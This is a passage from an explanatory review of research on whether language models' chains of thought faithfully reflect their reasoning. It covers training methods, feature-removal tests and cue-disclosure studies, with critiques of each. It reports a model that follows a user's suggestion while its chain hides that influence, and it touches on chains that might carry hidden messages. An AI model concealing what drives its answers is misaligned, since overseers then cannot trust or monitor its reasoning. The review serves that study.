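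Their last experiment shows what a study of training gains by predicting the answer that should follow an edit. They used DPO to make Qwen3-8B prefer answers that follow an edited structure over answers that ignore the edit. On chemistry grading, the share of cases where the answer matched the structure both before and after the edit rose from 52% to 73%. On factual claims, that share went from 31% to 29%, although accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and the share that matched before the edit rose from 72% to 93%. On this second task, the model's answers agreed with its reasoning far more often before an edit, but it was no better at following an edited structure, even though the training examples contained such edits.

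### Removing shared internal features

Text edits can't show whether a model does the same thing internally with and without its chain. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, a different group from the one behind CASE, test this with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to break a model's internal state into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. The test has four steps:

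1. The model answers a question directly, and the researchers record its internal state at the point where it gives the answer.
2. The model writes a chain and answers again, and they record the state at the same point.
3. They identify the features that are active in both states.
4. They remove these shared features from the state behind the direct answer and measure how far the answer's probability falls.

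The researchers ran the test on four benchmarks with five open models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Removing the shared features usually had a large effect, especially in the middle to late layers. Removing the same number of random features that were active in only one of the two states had almost no effect, even when it changed the state by the same amount, so the effect is specific to the shared features. Removing the shared features from the state after the chain also lowered the answer's probability.

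Measuring the similarity between the two states is a poor substitute for this experiment. When the similarity was above the median, the effect of removal was also above the median in 54% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if the two measures were unrelated.

Wang and colleagues take a large fall in probability as evidence of faithfulness, but they use only questions on which the direct answer and the answer after the chain agree. The shared features could therefore encode the chosen answer and not the reasons for it, and a chain containing only "The answer is B" might pass the test. One could check this with chains from other questions that have the same answer. If removing the features they share had as large an effect, the test would not be detecting shared reasoning.

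Unlike truncation, the test can give a high score to a model that would do the computation described in its chain even without writing the chain. Wang and colleagues also find that some shared concepts that matter to the answer never appear in the chain's text, so a large effect doesn't show that the chain is complete.

### Chains that other models can finish

If a different model can use a chain, the text must contain information that doesn't depend on the writer's private habits or hidden states. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes REMUL, a training method that rewards a model when other models can use its chain. A speaker model writes a chain, and the training program makes three shortened versions, keeping the first 25, 50 and 75% of its lines. Three listener models each receive the question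 with each version, continue the reasoning and answer. The speaker's reward is the number of these nine answers that match its own, whether or not its own is correct. A separate round of training on correct answers then restores accuracy.

These are averages for Qwen3-14B over four reasoning benchmarks. "Hint mentions" is the share of answers changed by a user's suggestion in which the model cites that suggestion, as detected by a keyword search.

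| Training | Accuracy (%) | Hint mentions (%) | Truncation area | Corruption area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 65.9 | 0.429 | 0.697 |
| Listener reward only | 48.1 | 69.9 | 0.483 | 0.739 |
| Correct answers only | 54.0 | 63.6 | 0.389 | 0.680 |
| Hint mentions only | 46.4 | 78.4 | 0.389 | 0.672 |
| REMUL | 53.0 | 68.4 | 0.462 | 0.728 |

The listener reward involves no hints or inserted mistakes, so the gains on those two measures are evidence of transfer, but they are small. One benchmark has 120 questions. If the hint changed a third of the answers, or 40, one more mention of the hint would raise the mention rate by 2.5 points.

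Training a model directly to mention hints raised the mention rate by 12.5 points but lowered both sensitivity scores on all four benchmarks. Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that the training treated only one symptom of unfaithfulness. The result may equally show that disclosing an influence and depending on the chain of thought are different properties. In either case, a lower sensitivity score doesn't mean that a model discloses less.

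REMUL also made phrases such as "Wait" 4 to 16% less frequent, depending on the benchmark. Sivakumaran and colleagues interpret this as more direct reasoning. It could also mean that the model corrects fewer of its mistakes, which might explain the higher corruption score.

The increase in hint mentions depends on the choice of listeners. On the two benchmarks checked, it was much smaller with three copies of the speaker than with a varied group. With a single random listener, mentions rose by about one point on one benchmark and fell slightly on the other. A varied group may prevent the speaker from relying on habits shared only by models of its own kind. But every listener sees the question, so agreement can also rise if the speaker favours answers that the others would give anyway. A control in which the listeners see the question but no chain would measure this effect.

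### Chains that predict other answers

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses one model, called a simulator, to predict how another model would answer a changed prompt. In the main setting, the original prompt contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the changed prompt leaves it out. The simulator sees the other model's original chain of thought and answer, while a control simulator sees only the answer. The difference in how well they predict shows how much the chain of thought helps.

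During training, chains that lead the simulator to a correct prediction become positive examples. When a chain leads it to a wrong prediction, the model rewrites the chain to state whether the cue influenced the answer. Rewrites that correct the prediction also become positive examples, and training makes the misleading originals less likely.

The score for cues combines two rates. Recall is the share of cue-influenced answers that the simulator identifies, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly leaves alone:

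score = √(recall × specificity)

A simulator that always attributes the answer to the cue has a specificity of 0 and therefore scores 0, so a model can't score well by mentioning the cue every time. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the score rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets, while the control simulator's score hardly changed. On one dataset, recall rose from 12% to 87% with false alarms below 3%. The score also rose for cues absent from training.

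In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's donut, and the prompt suggests that the answer is no. Before training, the model's chain plays down the offence and doesn't disclose that the model is following the suggestion. After training, the chain includes an argument that eating the donut was wrong and a statement that the model will adapt its answer to the user's view, and the final answer is no. A reader can tell from this chain that the model would have answered yes without the suggestion. Truncation and corruption tests can't provide this kind of evidence that a chain reveals an influence.

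The improvement was much smaller on cues that argue against an option, such as a hidden note calling it incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 53% to 57% on these cues, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% on cues that favour an option. When Hase and Potts tried more general changes to the question, such as asking about the least likely case instead of the most likely, prediction accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the control simulator improved as well, so the model's answers had become easier to predict but the chain added no more than before. Training on cues didn't carry over to the more general changes, or vice versa.

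This method changes the prompt but not the chain of thought, so it doesn't test whether the model follows its written steps. A model could accurately report a cue's influence even if the rest of its written argument had no effect on its answer.

### Answering without the question

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, train a model to answer from its chain alone. They call this Markovian because the answer depends only on the current text and not on what came before it. Instead of masking the question as CASE does, Viteri and colleagues delete it, so only the words of the chain can carry information to the answer. The reward compares the trained model with a frozen copy of the original, which writes its own chain c′:

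reward = log p(a | c) − log p₀(a | c′)

Here a is the correct answer, c is the trained model's chain, and p₀ is the frozen model's probability. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 19.6% to 57.1%, compared with 63.3% for a model trained the same way but with the question in view. The text of the new chains therefore contains most of what the model needs to answer.

They then damaged both models' chains in five ways, such as deleting words or replacing random characters. Across five question-answering tasks, the Markovian model lost an average of 8.9 points more accuracy than the other model. But the Markovian model had to answer without seeing the question, while the other could still see it. A fair comparison would test both models with and without the question.

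The evidence from other models is more informative. As Llama was trained, Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and even GPT-2 became better at predicting GSM8K answers from its chains of thought. Viteri and colleagues argue that GPT-2 is too weak to decode a hidden message, so the information must be in ordinary language. That seems right, but even a weak model can copy an answer stated in the chain. Repeating the test with the answer lines removed would show whether these models use the reasoning steps.

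The addition task offers better evidence about the steps. Before training, the model listed the 15 numbers and guessed a total. After training, it wrote running sums, and its accuracy rose from 1% to 98%. Viteri and colleagues still don't claim full faithfulness, because a chain of thought could be post hoc even so.

### What each claim needs

| Claim about the trained model | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
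|---|---|---|
| Edits change its answers more often | The same test before and after training, with repeated runs | The rise is no larger than the variation between runs |
| It makes more use of a finished chain | A rise on questions that neither version can answer directly, at matched confidence | The rise disappears after matching |
| It follows the steps and doesn't just copy the answer | Predicted new answers after edits to early steps, with no answer line | Only edits to the stated answer matter |
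| It responds to meaning and isn't just easier to disturb | A larger rise for harmful edits than for harmless ones, including kinds of edit absent from training | Harmless edits account for the rise, or only trained kinds of edit show it |
| It writes better reasoning | An improvement when the old model or an outside model reads the new chains, with answer lines removed | The improvement appears only with the new reader |
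| Its chains reveal what influenced the answer | Chains that help an outside model predict answers to changed prompts, for new kinds of influence | The chains add nothing to what the answers alone reveal, or decisive influences stay hidden |
| Its chains describe the computation behind the answer | The evidence above, plus internal experiments that link the stated steps to the answer | The answer depends on something that the chain omits or misrepresents |
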